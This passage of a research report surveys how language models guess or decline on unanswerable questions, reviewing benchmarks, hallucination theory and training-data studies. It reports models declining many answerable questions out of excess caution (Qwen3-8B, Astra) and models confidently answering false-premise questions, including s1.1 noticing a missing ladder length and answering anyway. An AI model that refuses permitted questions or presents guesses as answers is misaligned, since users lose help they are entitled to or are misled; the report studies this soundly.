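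A plausible explanation is that solving a sum exposes a missing number, while answering a question about current affairs doesn't expose an outdated fact. A model has to identify each quantity to work out a total, so a model that is good at this is more likely to notice that one is missing. The researchers treated a FreshQA question as unanswerable if its answer changed between the October and December 2024 editions of the dataset, after every model's training data had ended. Such a question looks normal, and a model that knows a lot about current affairs has probably learned the old answer and will repeat it, whereas a model that never learned any answer has more reason to decline.

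If this is right, many failures past the training cutoff are ordinary mistakes, because the model has good grounds for confidence in a fact that used to be true. To avoid them, it would have to account for when its training data ended and how quickly that kind of fact changes. But the evidence is only a correlation across models from different developers, and differences in post-training could also produce it.

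### Invented terms

Invented terms test whether a model recognizes that it has never encountered something. In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) generated more than 60,000 of them from pieces of real terms. For example, they joined parts of "enteric" and "macromolecule" to make "entermolecule", then substituted it for "nuclear" in "nuclear chemistry". For names, they combined a common pattern with a rarer word, as in "Battle for Wagner". They discarded every candidate that appeared in a collection of more than 2 trillion tokens of text. A few of the remaining terms may exist elsewhere, but most are very unlikely to.

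Jung and Gonen asked models whether each thing existed, and separately asked for its meaning, date or place, which assumes it exists. Their hallucination rate is the share of replies in which the model does not decline. The table gives average rates for terms and names, calculated from their results.

| Model | Asked whether the thing exists | Asked its meaning, date or place |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 15% | 23% |
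| Qwen 3 4B | 6% | 16% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4% | 10% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 3% | 8% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 6% | 22% |
| Llama 3 8B | 11% | 7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 9% | 26% |

Qwen 3 improved steadily up to 14 billion parameters, but the 32-billion model did almost as badly as the smallest one when the question assumed that an invented thing existed. On the same kind of question, Llama 3 70B's failure rate was more than three times that of the 8-billion model. Yet the 70B model was slightly better at recognizing invented things when asked directly. It failed more often because it was more likely to go along with the question, and its failures don't show that it was worse at telling real things from invented ones.

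The smaller models may also have declined more questions of every kind. Jung and Gonen tested several mid-sized models on well-known real concepts and found that the models most likely to decline questions about invented concepts, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 8B, also tended to decline more questions about real ones. They didn't test the 14-, 32- and 70-billion-parameter models this way. The reversal at the largest sizes is clear, but part of it may be a side effect of answering more questions about real concepts.

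Further training can change the hallucination rate as much as model size does. On invented medical terms, the rate was 90.1% for Gemma 3 4B and 47.2% for MedGemma 4B, a version that Google trained for medicine. But medical training raised Mistral 7B's rate from 67% to 76%, and legal training raised it from 64% to 90% on invented legal terms. Learning a field's real vocabulary evidently doesn't teach a model to reject false vocabulary. The training examples may matter more, especially whether any of them show a model declining to explain an unfamiliar term.

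The results may also apply to real concepts that are rare. Across 64 combinations of model, dataset and question type, the rate at which models declined to answer questions about invented concepts correlated strongly with the rate for rare real concepts (0.76), and much less with the rate for common ones (0.32). A model that is cautious about invented concepts is therefore usually cautious about rare ones too. This is compatible with Fan and colleagues' finding that models guess more about little-documented items than about invented ones.

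A model can decline to answer a question and still say something false in its reply. Jung and Gonen examined 64 replies in which a model declined to answer and found that 11 contained false information about related subjects.

### Declining too much

*Know2Guess* divides its 1,200 questions into four zones to detect excessive caution as well as guessing. Zone A has well-known facts, Zone B has less familiar ones, and Zone C has answerable questions with a distraction added, such as a plausible wrong answer. The 240 questions in Zone D have no answer. Some are about invented things, such as the artist behind a mural in a town that doesn't exist. Others are about unsupported links between familiar ideas, or leave out a necessary detail, as in a question about which of two identical folders somebody moved.

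| Model | Right, of answerable questions | Declined, of answerable questions | Declined, of unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 41% | 0.1% | 11% |
| Qwen3-8B | 34% | 36% | 100% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 44% | 4% | 94% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 48% | 6% | 92% |

Qwen3-8B and Llama-3-8B are almost the same size and fail in opposite ways. Qwen3-8B never invented an answer in Zone D, but it declined over a third of the questions that had answers. Not all of that was over-declining, because it was right on only 54% of the questions it answered and would probably have got no more than about half of the declined ones right. Llama-3-8B attempted nearly everything. Qwen3.5-9B and the Mistral model did reasonably well both at answering the questions that had answers and at declining those that didn't, and the larger of the two was not better overall.

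Llama-3-8B declined far more questions after a small change in its instructions. The standard prompt told it to decline only when the answer was unknown or couldn't be determined. A shorter prompt, which began "Answer the question or explicitly abstain", raised the share of Zone D questions it declined from 11% to 73%, while its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 41% to 37%. The model's weights were the same under both prompts, so its original score mostly reflected a tendency to answer rather than an inability to tell the questions apart.

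Test questions can also leak into training data, a problem called contamination, and a model might then recall the answers. *Know2Guess* uses a computer program to generate the questions in Zone D and never puts questions built from the same template in both the development and test portions. It also labels the public questions in the other zones by the risk that models had already seen them. But matching high-risk and low-risk questions by zone, subject and format left only ten in each group, and the differences in accuracy went in both directions, so the labels can't show how much contamination affected the scores.

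A more serious weakness is that Zone D questions can be recognized by their wording. The researchers trained a simple classifier that uses only words and strings of letters. Given one question from Zone D and one from the other zones, it ranks the Zone D question as more likely to be unanswerable 98% of the time. Its clues included words such as "observatory" and "festival". A model could do well by recognizing this style, so even a perfect score in Zone D is weak evidence that the model knows the limits of its knowledge.

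### The effect of training models to reason

In *AbstentionBench*, two reasoning models declined fewer of the questions they should have than the ordinary models they were made from, even though writing out intermediate steps before answering might be expected to help them notice a flawed question. DeepSeek R1 Distill declined 46%, against 66% for Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 declined 43%, against 71% for Qwen 2.5 32B. The average drop was 24 percentage points, or about a third. The drop also appeared on maths and science questions, the subjects in which reasoning models are supposed to excel.

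The written reasoning shows that a model can identify a flaw in a question and answer anyway. One question was about how fast the top of a ladder was sliding down a wall, but it omitted the ladder's length. In its reasoning, s1.1 pointed out several times that the length was missing, tried a few possible lengths, and then picked one of the four answer options. The test design may have contributed, because the researchers stopped the reasoning after about 4,000 tokens and inserted the words "Final Answer", which encourages a model to choose an option.

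The researchers suspect that rewards for correct answers make models more likely to give definite ones. Tülu 3, an open family of models, allows a more direct test, because its developers released a version from each stage of post-training. After they added rewards for verifiably correct answers, the 8-billion-parameter model declined 51% of unanswerable questions, down from 53%, and the 70-billion-parameter model declined 66%, down from 67%. These drops are much smaller than those of s1.1 and DeepSeek R1 Distill, which learned by imitating written-out solutions. Their training examples may have taught them that every problem has a solution. OpenAI's o1, also a reasoning model, declined 66%, about as many as the ordinary models, so training a model to reason doesn't have to make it worse at declining.

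More time to reason has mixed effects. When the researchers let s1.1 reason for longer, it solved more of the answerable problems, but it declined no more of the incomplete maths problems in one set and declined fewer in another. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) gave models instructions for a robot that referred to missing or ambiguous objects. Within OpenAI's GPT-5.4 family, model size had little effect on how often the models declined, and they declined less often with more reasoning effort. In Jung and Gonen's test, by contrast, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b gave meanings for 55% of the invented terms at low effort and 41% at medium effort. But those figures exclude replies that ran out of space before reaching an answer, which happened often at higher effort.

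### Tests of models from 2026

Some newer models are much better at rejecting false premises. Peter Gostev's BullshitBench, published by the model-ranking company Arena, has 100 questions that use real technical terms in ways that make no sense. Claude Sonnet 4.6 clearly rejected 91% of them, GPT-5.4 rejected 48% and DeepSeek V3.2 rejected 13%. According to The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts*, models from every developer accepted nonsense at least half the time until late 2025. Larger models tended to do better, but Qwen 3.5, with 397 billion parameters, scored 78%, far above DeepSeek V3.2, which has 685 billion. Anthropic's models improved rapidly with each generation, but Google's score fell from 48% to 37% between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Arena concludes that developers can train this ability and that it doesn't simply come with size.

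BullshitBench has no sensible questions for comparison, so it can't show whether a model also declines questions it should answer. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) includes such questions in its audit of a small model that runs on people's own devices. The model gave made-up answers to 69% of 110 questions with false premises and wrongly declined 0.7% of 150 ordinary questions. Comparable small models had made-up answer rates 43 to 62 percentage points lower on the false-premise questions, so a model doesn't need to be large to notice many false premises.

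Agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, also need to recognise when they should not act. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tests this with pairs of tasks, one that an agent should carry out and one on which it should hold back. Google's Gemini 3 Flash completed 92% of the tasks it should have carried out and held back on 44% of the others. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a larger and newer model, scored 90% and 65%. Claude Opus 4.7 was more cautious, scoring 76% and 79%, but it and Gemini 3.1 Pro each got both tasks right in about 59% of pairs.

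Even the newest models can decline questions for reasons mostly unrelated to whether an answer exists. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) gives models multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, then replaces the right answer with another wrong one. When the right answer was present, GPT-5.6 Sol declined 0.2% of the questions, the Claude models 36% to 49%, and GPT-6 Astra 63%. Removing the right answer raised these rates by only 1.5 to 11.1 percentage points, and the increase was statistically significant only for Astra and Claude Fable 5.1.

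The increases are small partly because the questions are hard. A model that doesn't know the answer has good reason to decline whether or not the right option is there. But GPT-5.6 Sol almost always chose an option, even when all of them were wrong, so the difficulty of the questions doesn't explain its result. Earlier models had the same problem. *Do LLMs Know When to NOT Answer?* (Madhusudhan, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) removed the right options from questions about South Indian classical music. GPT-3.5 Turbo chose "I don't know / none of the above" for under 1% of these questions, and GPT-4 Turbo for 33%. A warning about the consequences of wrong answers raised GPT-4 Turbo's figure to 51%, but the share of answerable questions it got right fell from 48% to 43%.

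The most encouraging results come from *EarthRecord* (2026), which tests agents on changes in land over four decades of satellite images. Each model attempted the twelve questions that can't be answered from the available evidence three times. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol each declined in 35 of the 36 attempts, Astra in all 36, and Gemini 3 Flash in only 5. On questions that required recognizing something in the images, Opus 5.5 declined about 4% of the time and GPT-6 Sol about 5%. Astra declined 39% of the time, usually without looking at an image. It declined 25 of these questions in all three attempts, but Opus 5.5 answered 12 of those 25 correctly every time, so much of Astra's caution was excessive. Twelve unanswerable questions are too few to rank the models precisely, but they are enough to show that a current model can be careful and still be helpful.

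### Reasoning or knowing one's limits

Whether more capable models do better on these questions depends on how they could detect the flaw. Questions with a missing number mainly test reasoning, and stronger models tend to detect the gap more often, unless their training has taught them to fill it. Invented terms mainly test whether a model can recognize the limits of its knowledge. Larger models can often identify these terms as invented when asked directly, but some explain them anyway. Questions about events after the training cutoff also test whether a model can recognize those limits, and the available evidence suggests that more accurate models do worse on them. To detect a false premise, a model has to compare the question with what it has learned. Scale seems to help somewhat with this, but training can matter more.

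A model's confidence doesn't reliably drop when a question rests on a false premise. In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, Wagner (2026) studied five open models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. Their confidence, measured from token probabilities, was generally higher for right answers than for wrong ones, but it barely separated wrong answers to ordinary questions from answers to unanswerable ones. On real questions from Reddit, the models were about as confident when a question's assumption was false as when it was sound. The one model tested on invented countries was noticeably less confident about them. So a model that declines whenever its confidence is low might decline questions about invented names but still answer questions with false premises.

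When told to check the premise, a model objected to sound premises as well as false ones. Wagner trained a probe to detect false premises from the model's activations, and asked the model to check the premise only when the probe flagged the question. This tripled the share of the model's objections that were justified. The probe was far from perfect, but it did better than a classifier given only the question's text. The models' activations therefore contained some information about which questions were flawed that the models didn't use in their ordinary answers.

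## Theory: what next-word training implies for facts seen rarely or never

Pretraining rewards a model for matching its probabilities to the text and does not specifically reward admitting ignorance. A model that has learned this task well will therefore guess when asked about a fact missing from its training data. Theorists have proved a minimum rate at which such a model produces falsehoods. This minimum depends on how many facts are rare in the data, and it no longer applies once post-training has taught the model to decline to answer.

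### What the pretraining loss rewards

Each step of pretraining computes a penalty called the loss. The loss is −ln *q*, where *q* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. It is 0 when *q* is 1 and 0.69 when *q* is one half, and it grows without limit as *q* approaches zero.

Suppose a text gives the birthday of somebody the model has no information about, and each date is a single token. The model's average loss is lowest if it gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365, which makes its loss ln 365, or 5.90, whichever date comes next. If it instead puts half of its probability on 1 March and spreads the rest evenly over the other dates, its loss is 0.69 if 1 March is right and 6.59 if it is wrong, for an average of 6.57 across the 365 dates. Putting 99% on 1 March raises the average to 10.47.

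But an answer to "When is her birthday?" contains only one date. If the program draws that date from the even spread, it is wrong 364 times in 365. Always printing the most probable date wouldn't help, because a tiny preference for one date carries no information about this person. It would only make the guess harder to detect, because the program would give the same date each time the question was repeated.

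This arithmetic contradicts Alexander's claim in *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* that training leaves wrong guesses unpunished. His own outline of training includes a step in which a wrong prediction changes the weights. A commenter on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, objected more precisely that a model in pretraining assigns a probability to every possible token rather than picking one, and the loss depends on the probability it gave to the right token.

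If a made-up history essay is right one time in a million, the pretraining loss is lowest on average when the model gives that essay a probability of one in a million, and any higher probability is penalized. A confident-sounding answer appears only when the program samples one possibility and prints it without its probability. Alexander is right that a pretrained model guesses, but it does so because someone asks for a single answer from a system trained to assign probabilities. His account of unpunished guessing fits tests scored by accuracy much better than it fits pretraining.

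The same loss determines how often a pretrained model declines to answer. Suppose 1% of the texts that bring up a stranger's birthday continue with "I don't know" and the rest give a date. The model minimizes its loss by giving "I don't know" a probability of 1%. Raising that probability to 50% would increase its average loss by 0.64, almost as much as the 0.67 increase from putting half its probability on one arbitrary date.

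Another problem is that the 1% reflects how often the writers didn't know the date, while the model's ignorance depends on what its training data contained. A biographer who writes "she was born on" nearly always gives the date next. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, note that a sentence seldom breaks off with "actually never mind, I have no idea", so a good predictor of text will seldom do so either.

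### From producing statements to judging them

In their 2026 *Nature* article, Kalai and colleagues formalize this intuition by proving that a calibrated model's error rate at producing statements is at least about twice its error rate at sorting statements into true and false. If nothing in the data helps the model tell true birthdays from false ones, it will therefore produce false ones.

The theorem starts with a finite set of plausible texts, divided into a set *V* of valid texts and a set *E* of errors. |*V*| and |*E*| are the number of texts in each. The training text follows a probability distribution *p*, which gives errors zero probability because the theorem assumes perfect data. The trained model has its own distribution, *p̂*. Its error rate is *p̂*(*E*), the total probability it gives to errors.

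For the sorting task, half of the statements are valid ones drawn from *p* and half are errors picked evenly from *E*. The model itself acts as the sorter. A statement counts as "valid" if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, and as an "error" otherwise. The misclassification rate is the share of the mixture that this rule sorts wrongly. Theorem 1 is then:

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |*V*|/|*E*| − *δ*

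The term |*V*|/|*E*| is small whenever there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, *δ*, roughly measures miscalibration. If *T* is the set of statements above the threshold, *δ* is the absolute difference between how often such statements occur in the model's output, *p̂*(*T*), and in the training text, *p*(*T*).

The proof treats the two kinds of sorting error separately. Each false statement that the model sorts as valid makes up 1/(2|*E*|) of the mixture, but the model produces it with probability above 1/|*E*|, more than twice its share of the mixture. This explains the factor of 2 above the threshold.

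The valid statements that the model sorts as errors lie below the threshold. If they make up a share *b* of the training text, they make up *b*/2 of the mixture. The model must place at least *b* − *δ* of its probability below the threshold, because otherwise its miscalibration would exceed *δ*. Valid statements there can account for at most |*V*|/|*E*| of this, since there are at most |*V*| of them and each has probability at most 1/|*E*|. The rest falls on errors. Adding the two parts gives the theorem.

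The unknown birthday is a good test of the formula. There is one valid date and 364 errors, and the model gives each date a probability of 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364. It therefore classifies all 365 dates as errors. This is wrong only for the true date, but that date makes up half of the mixture, so the model misclassifies half of the mixture. No date is above the threshold, so *δ* is zero. The theorem gives a minimum error rate of 1 − 1/364, or 99.725%, and the actual rate is 364/365, or 99.726%.

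Pretraining tends to make *δ* small. Kalai and colleagues consider multiplying the probability of every statement above the threshold by a number *s*, then rescaling all the probabilities so that they total 1. They show that *δ* is exactly how steeply the loss changes as *s* moves away from 1. If statements above the threshold make up 40% of the training text but only 30% of the model's output, a small increase in their probability lowers the loss. If the model is flexible enough to allow this adjustment, training will keep making it until *δ* is close to zero.

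Calibration in this sense is a weak requirement, but it still rules out two models that avoid all errors by predicting text poorly. A model that always prints "I don't know" puts all its probability on a text that is rare in the data, so its *δ* is close to 1. A model that only repeats statements from its training data never produces the valid statements missing from that data, so its *δ* is roughly the share of text that those missing statements make up.

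Theorem 2 extends the result to questions. It has the same form, but |*V*| becomes the largest number of valid replies to any question and |*E*| becomes the smallest number of wrong replies.

### A minimum error rate for arbitrary facts

Theorem 3 applies this to facts that follow no pattern. In its simplified setting, the right answer to each question is drawn at random from a list of possible answers, independently of the others. "I don't know" is also a valid reply, and each question has a fixed probability of getting that reply in the training text. The training data consist of *N* question-reply pairs.

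A question is a singleton if it appears with an answer exactly once in those pairs. The singleton rate, *sr*, is the number of singletons divided by *N*. With a probability of at least 99%, any learning method produces a model for which:

error rate ≥ *sr* − 2/|*E*| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*

|*E*| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. The 2 appears because each question has at most two valid replies, the right answer and "I don't know". The third term allows for an unlucky sample of training data. In the article's supplement, Kalai and colleagues derive it as 6 ln(3*N*/*γ*)/√*N*, where *γ* is the accepted chance that the bound fails. With *γ* at 1%, the top of the fraction is 34.2 + 6 ln *N*, and they round 34.2 up to 35 in the theorem.

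The article illustrates the result with birthdays. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a pretrained model should give false answers on at least 20% of birthday facts. That figure leaves out the correction terms, which the table includes for a perfectly calibrated model (*δ* = 0) and 364 wrong dates per person. The table's last column comes from the second half of the theorem, which describes a calibrated model whose error rate is at most *sr* − *sr*/(|*E*| + 1) + 13/√*N*, where |*E*| is the largest number of wrong answers to any question, also 364 here.

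| Training examples | Allowance for sampling | No calibrated model can be below | One calibrated model is at or below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 11.8 points | 7.7% | 21.2% |
| 100 million | 1.5 points | 18.0% | 20.1% |
| 10 billion | 0.2 points | 19.3% | 20.0% |

With fewer than about 330,000 examples, the lower limit is negative and rules nothing out. As the data grow, it approaches 19.5%, so "at least 20%" is a rounded figure for very large training sets. The two limits also get closer together, so nobody can prove a much higher minimum for calibrated models in this setting.

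The singleton rate is a share of training examples, not of people. Suppose ten statements about birthdays include six about Albert Einstein, two about Marie Curie, and one each about two unknown people. Two of the four people appear only once, but the singleton rate is 2 in 10. The error rate in the theorem is likewise weighted by how often each question comes up in the training text. Most questions on a test such as AA-Omniscience are about obscure facts, so a calibrated model that always answered could have a much higher error rate there than the singleton rate of its training data.

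### Why facts seen once predict errors on facts never seen

Singletons matter in the theorem because they show how much is missing from the training data, not because a model must get them wrong. The model behind the last column of the table memorizes every fact in its training data, including those that appear once, and makes all its errors on questions whose answers it has never seen. It declines to answer those questions at exactly the rate found in the training text, and spreads the rest of its probability evenly over the possible answers.

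This idea comes from Alan Turing, and the statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953. Suppose a collector catches 100 butterflies, of which 20 belong to species she has caught only once. The chance that her next butterfly belongs to a new species is about 20%. To see why, we can set aside each of the 100 in turn and check whether its species occurs among the other 99. It is missing in exactly 20 cases, so about a fifth of butterflies belong to species missing from a collection of this size.

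In statistics, the missing mass is the chance of drawing something new. Kalai and colleagues adapt Turing's estimate of it to data that include "I don't know". With a million training examples, their estimate has a 99% chance of being within about 1.1 percentage points of the true missing mass.

The remaining step is to show that a model can't sort true from false on the missing questions. The answers to these questions are random and unrelated to the training data, so the mathematics would be the same if the answers were drawn at random after training. Whatever rule the model uses, it will misclassify half of the relevant mixture on average. Theorem 2 doubles that amount, so the minimum error rate is roughly the missing mass.

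The theorem covers any method that learns from *N* examples, whatever the model's size, because no amount of computing power can recover a random date that the data don't contain. A larger model may still retain more of the facts in the data, which is consistent with the strong link between size and accuracy on AA-Omniscience. But pretraining alone doesn't teach it to decline more often when an answer is missing.

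More data will help only if the share of singletons falls. Kalai and Vempala point out that in many collections, the share of items that appear just once stays roughly constant as the collection grows. Developers also remove duplicate documents from training data, and many unremarkable facts, such as those in the minutes of a town meeting, appear in only one document.

Theorem 3 generalizes Kalai and Vempala's earlier bound, which covered models that produce text without being asked a question and didn't allow for "I don't know". Their example of a typical fact was that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. If half of the posts about people's lunches contain a fact that occurs only once (a singleton), a calibrated model should invent about half of the lunches it describes. According to Kalai and colleagues, experiments by Miao and Kearns largely support the relationship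 between singletons, calibration and false statements.

The errors the theorem describes are guesses in this report's sense, at least when there are many possible answers. A calibrated model that gives a date for a stranger's birthday assigns that date a probability of about 1/365. The theory doesn't explain why a model would give a falsehood 95% confidence. One likely source of such confidence is a falsehood repeated in the training text, which the theorem excludes by assuming error-free training data.

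The result also depends on the assumption that facts are arbitrary. A model can infer that somebody who eats at the same restaurant every day probably ate there on Tuesday, and Kalai and Vempala accept that such patterns could make models invent facts less often. They also acknowledge that error rates might be lower for real documents, which contain several connected facts, than for their idealized ones. Kalai and colleagues expect other real-world conditions to raise error rates, since training data contain errors and people ask questions in ways that the data don't cover.

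### Errors on facts that appear many times

National capitals appear so often that their singleton rate is practically zero, and Theorem 3 therefore sets no minimum for them. The same should be true of references to books and articles, because people publish work to publicize it, and a title usually appears on the author's web page, in catalogues and in other people's references. Yet models are notorious for inventing references. Kalai and Vempala conclude that missing data probably isn't the cause, except perhaps for very recent publications.

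They suggest limited capacity instead. A model may have far more parameters than there are articles, but those parameters also have to store everything else it has learned. Kalai and colleagues add that a neural network stores titles less reliably than an ordinary database. A developer could therefore reduce invented references by letting the model consult a database, even one built entirely from the model's own training data. Such a database would not help with a birthday that the training data never contained.

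Theorem 4 covers errors that come from a poor model. It applies to multiple-choice questions with one right answer and no option to decline:

error rate ≥ 2 × (1 − 1/*C*) × opt(*G*)

*C* is the smallest number of choices on any question. *G* is the set of all sorting rules that a given type of model can produce with different weights and thresholds, and opt(*G*) is the lowest misclassification rate among them. If even the best version of a model sorts badly, the model will also answer badly, however much data it has.

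For example, a trigram model, a common type in the 1980s and 1990s, predicts each word from only the two words before it. It must choose "her mind" or "his mind" to complete each of two prompts, "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of". Both prompts end with the same two words, so the model can't distinguish them, and its best misclassification rate is one half. With two choices, the theorem gives an error rate of at least 2 × ½ × ½, or 50%. A model that considers more of the sentence can have a lower error rate, which is why the type of model matters here but not in Theorem 3.

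Letter counting belongs in the same category, because DeepSeek-V3 represents DEEPSEEK as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K. Kalai and colleagues report in their 2025 preprint that DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 reliably counts letters by spelling words out letter by letter. They assume the two models had similar training data, in which case the difference is in how the models work through the problem.

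### How a model can escape the minimum

The theorems set no minimum error rate for a finished chatbot. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that never hallucinates, built from a calculator and a database of questions and answers. It can give the chemical symbol for gold and work out 3 + 8, and it replies "I don't know" to everything else. The bound allows this because the program's *δ* is large, since "I don't know" is far more common in its answers than in the text it learned from.

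Post-training can move a language model in the same direction. The *Nature* article even concludes that models after post-training should be poorly calibrated. Calibration here has the theorem's meaning, which is how well the model's output matches its training text. A model that often declines to answer can be poorly calibrated in this sense even if its confidence in the answers it does give matches how often they are right.

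There is some evidence that post-training worsens calibration. OpenAI found that after pretraining, the probabilities GPT-4 gave to answers on a multiple-choice test closely matched how often those answers were correct. The match was worse after reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards good responses. Kalai and Vempala consider this consistent with their theory, but they note that the test measured the probabilities of four options, not the kind of calibration in their theorem.

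The theory predicts how a pretrained model will behave before it is modified, while the behaviour of the final product depends on what its developer does afterwards. The theory is therefore consistent with the benchmark results, in which models with similar knowledge differed greatly from one release to the next in how often they declined to answer.

### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Ziwei Xu and others went further in 2024, using computability theory, which studies what no computer program can do, to argue that hallucination is inevitable for any language model. Kalai and colleagues reply in their preprint that it is inevitable only for base models, which have only been pretrained, and offer the database with a calculator as a counterexample.

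Much of this disagreement depends on how a proof treats "I don't know". A model that must answer every question correctly will sometimes fail, because some problems are too hard for any program. If the model is allowed to decline those problems, it can avoid all falsehoods, but it may have to leave many questions unanswered. Kalai and colleagues accept that no AI system can break the laws of computational complexity, and they count "I don't know" as a valid reply to a request to decrypt a securely encrypted message.

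Kleinberg and Mullainathan showed in 2024 that a program shown only valid examples of an unknown language can eventually produce new examples that are all valid. But Kalai and colleagues, summarizing this line of work, write that for many kinds of language, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones.

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, challenge the central role of calibration. They prove that, within Kalai and Vempala's framework, being miscalibrated isn't enough to keep a model from hallucinating. For example, a model that gives 1 January as every stranger's birthday with 99% confidence is badly calibrated but still wrong nearly every time. Hallucination depends instead on whether the model ever produces a statement that wasn't in its training data, which they call innovation.

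The proof assumes that the world contains at most *K* facts, that the training data leave |*U*| possible statements unseen, and that, given those data, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. Each unseen statement therefore has at most a *K*/|*U*| chance of being true. With 1,000 facts and a million unseen statements, that chance is at most 0.1%, so on average at least 99.9% of the model's new statements will be false.

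Under the weaker of Kalai and Vempala's two sets of assumptions, their bound became uninformative for very large training sets, which left open the possibility that more data alone would eliminate hallucination. Das and Srivastava's bound doesn't weaken as the training set grows, so a model that produces new statements must still get most of them wrong.

This strengthens the case that pretraining leads to falsehoods, but it doesn't refute Kalai and colleagues' reply. Recalling a known fact isn't innovation, and neither is saying "I don't know" if the training data contain that phrase. Das and Srivastava's condition therefore permits miscalibration that comes from declining to answer, but not careless miscalibration. They also suggest that feedback on whether statements are true could reduce hallucination in a model that still innovates.

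The framework's definition of a fact is a more serious limitation. A statement is true if it can occur in the source of the training data, so for a model trained on Wikipedia, anything that Wikipedia doesn't contain is a hallucination. A correct sum that nobody has written down would also count as one. Das and Srivastava tried a looser standard in an experiment with simple word-sequence models trained on 2,350 short customer reviews. The share of new sentences closely tracked the share that human and AI judges rejected, but the judges decided only whether each sentence could be a review and didn't check any facts.

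A useful assistant has to produce new statements, so it can't avoid errors by only repeating its training data. It has to distinguish new statements it can work out from those it could only invent. Kalai and Vempala illustrate the difference with a book title and the inequality 17 < 124,398. It's possible that neither has ever appeared in print, but anyone who understands numbers can safely write the inequality, while a made-up title is almost certainly false.

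## Experiments on training data: how exposure to a fact shapes the answer

Models recall a fact more reliably when it appears more often in their training data, and larger models recall rarer facts. When a model can't recall an answer, its response depends largely on how its developer fine-tuned it to handle unfamiliar questions. When researchers fine-tuned copies of one model on different responses to such questions, some copies guessed and others declined.

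### Counting the documents behind an answer

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, measured how real models' accuracy on trivia questions depends on how many training documents mention both the subject of the question and its answer. The theorems about singletons don't describe this relationship. For a question about the city where Dante was born, they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence, using a program that recognizes names of people, places and things to search 2.1 terabytes of training text. The largest BLOOM model, with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were ten such documents, and more than 55% when there were 10,000.

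These counts overstate how often a model has seen a fact. When the researchers read a sample of 300 documents, only a third contained enough information to answer the question. They also discarded every question with a count of zero, because a zero probably meant the program had missed a name. Their results therefore cover rare and common facts, but not facts missing from the training data.

People who could read the relevant Wikipedia text did best on questions about rare facts, which suggests that these questions are not inherently harder. The researchers also tested the effect of exposure directly. They trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on a large collection of web text, chose 100 questions from each frequency band, and deleted every document that mentioned both the name in a question and the name in its answer. This removed about 30% of the collection, and they trained a second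 model on the rest.

The second model did much worse on questions that had many relevant documents in the original training data. The difference was small on questions with few such documents, because the original model had rarely answered those correctly either. This is much stronger evidence that exposure causes recall than a correlation would be. But the researchers counted only correct answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether the wrong ones were guesses or ordinary mistakes.

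### Whether larger models reach rarer facts

Early studies reached different conclusions about whether larger models do better on rare facts. Kandpal and colleagues found that they do. On questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, BLOOM's accuracy rose by a steady amount with each tenfold increase in size. But the gains were small. If the trend continued, a model would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match people who have the text in front of them, although the paper's introduction gives a figure a thousand times lower.

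Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, were more pessimistic. They built PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions, and used Wikipedia page views to estimate how often people write about each subject. On the 4,000 least popular subjects, accuracy was 15% for a model with 6 billion parameters, 16% for one with 20 billion, and 19% for a version of GPT-3. Larger models improved mostly on popular subjects. The researchers concluded that larger models can remember somewhat less popular facts, but that no practical increase in size would let them remember many obscure ones.

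The studies disagree partly because they used different questions. Mallen and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found larger gains because their questions were mostly about popular subjects. Models can also guess the answers to some PopQA questions, such as a person's country from their name, or the colour of an object, for which models often said red. Small models can make these guesses as well as large ones, which would help to narrow the gap between their scores on obscure subjects.

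Newer and larger models know more facts. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, sorted 1,400 questions into seven tiers of obscurity and tested 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. A tenfold increase in size raised accuracy by 7 percentage points in the easiest tier (where most models already did well), 30 in the fourth, and 2 in the hardest. Part of this pattern comes from the test's design, because Li assigned questions to tiers according to which of six reference models, from small to large, could answer them. But the results in the middle tiers clearly show that large models know many facts that small ones don't.

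Li also found that, among models of the same size, newer ones were not detectably better at these questions. On reasoning benchmarks, by contrast, small models now match much larger ones from a few years ago. A model can work out the answer to a reasoning problem, but it has to store a fact such as the year a contest was founded.

A model's measured boundary can also shrink without any loss of knowledge. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 62% on the test, compared with 74% for Opus 4.6. Li attributes most of this fall to the newer model declining to answer more often, which counts the same as a wrong answer on the test.

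Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, measured size and coverage together. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, and scored each reference from 0 to 1 for accuracy and relevance. The topics ranged from climate change, with about 1.2 million published works, to preventing school dropout in rural areas, with 32. For the 16 models in their main analysis, the scores roughly followed an S-shaped curve:

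score = *σ*(1.48 log₁₀ *P* + 0.46 log₁₀ *S* − 5.19)

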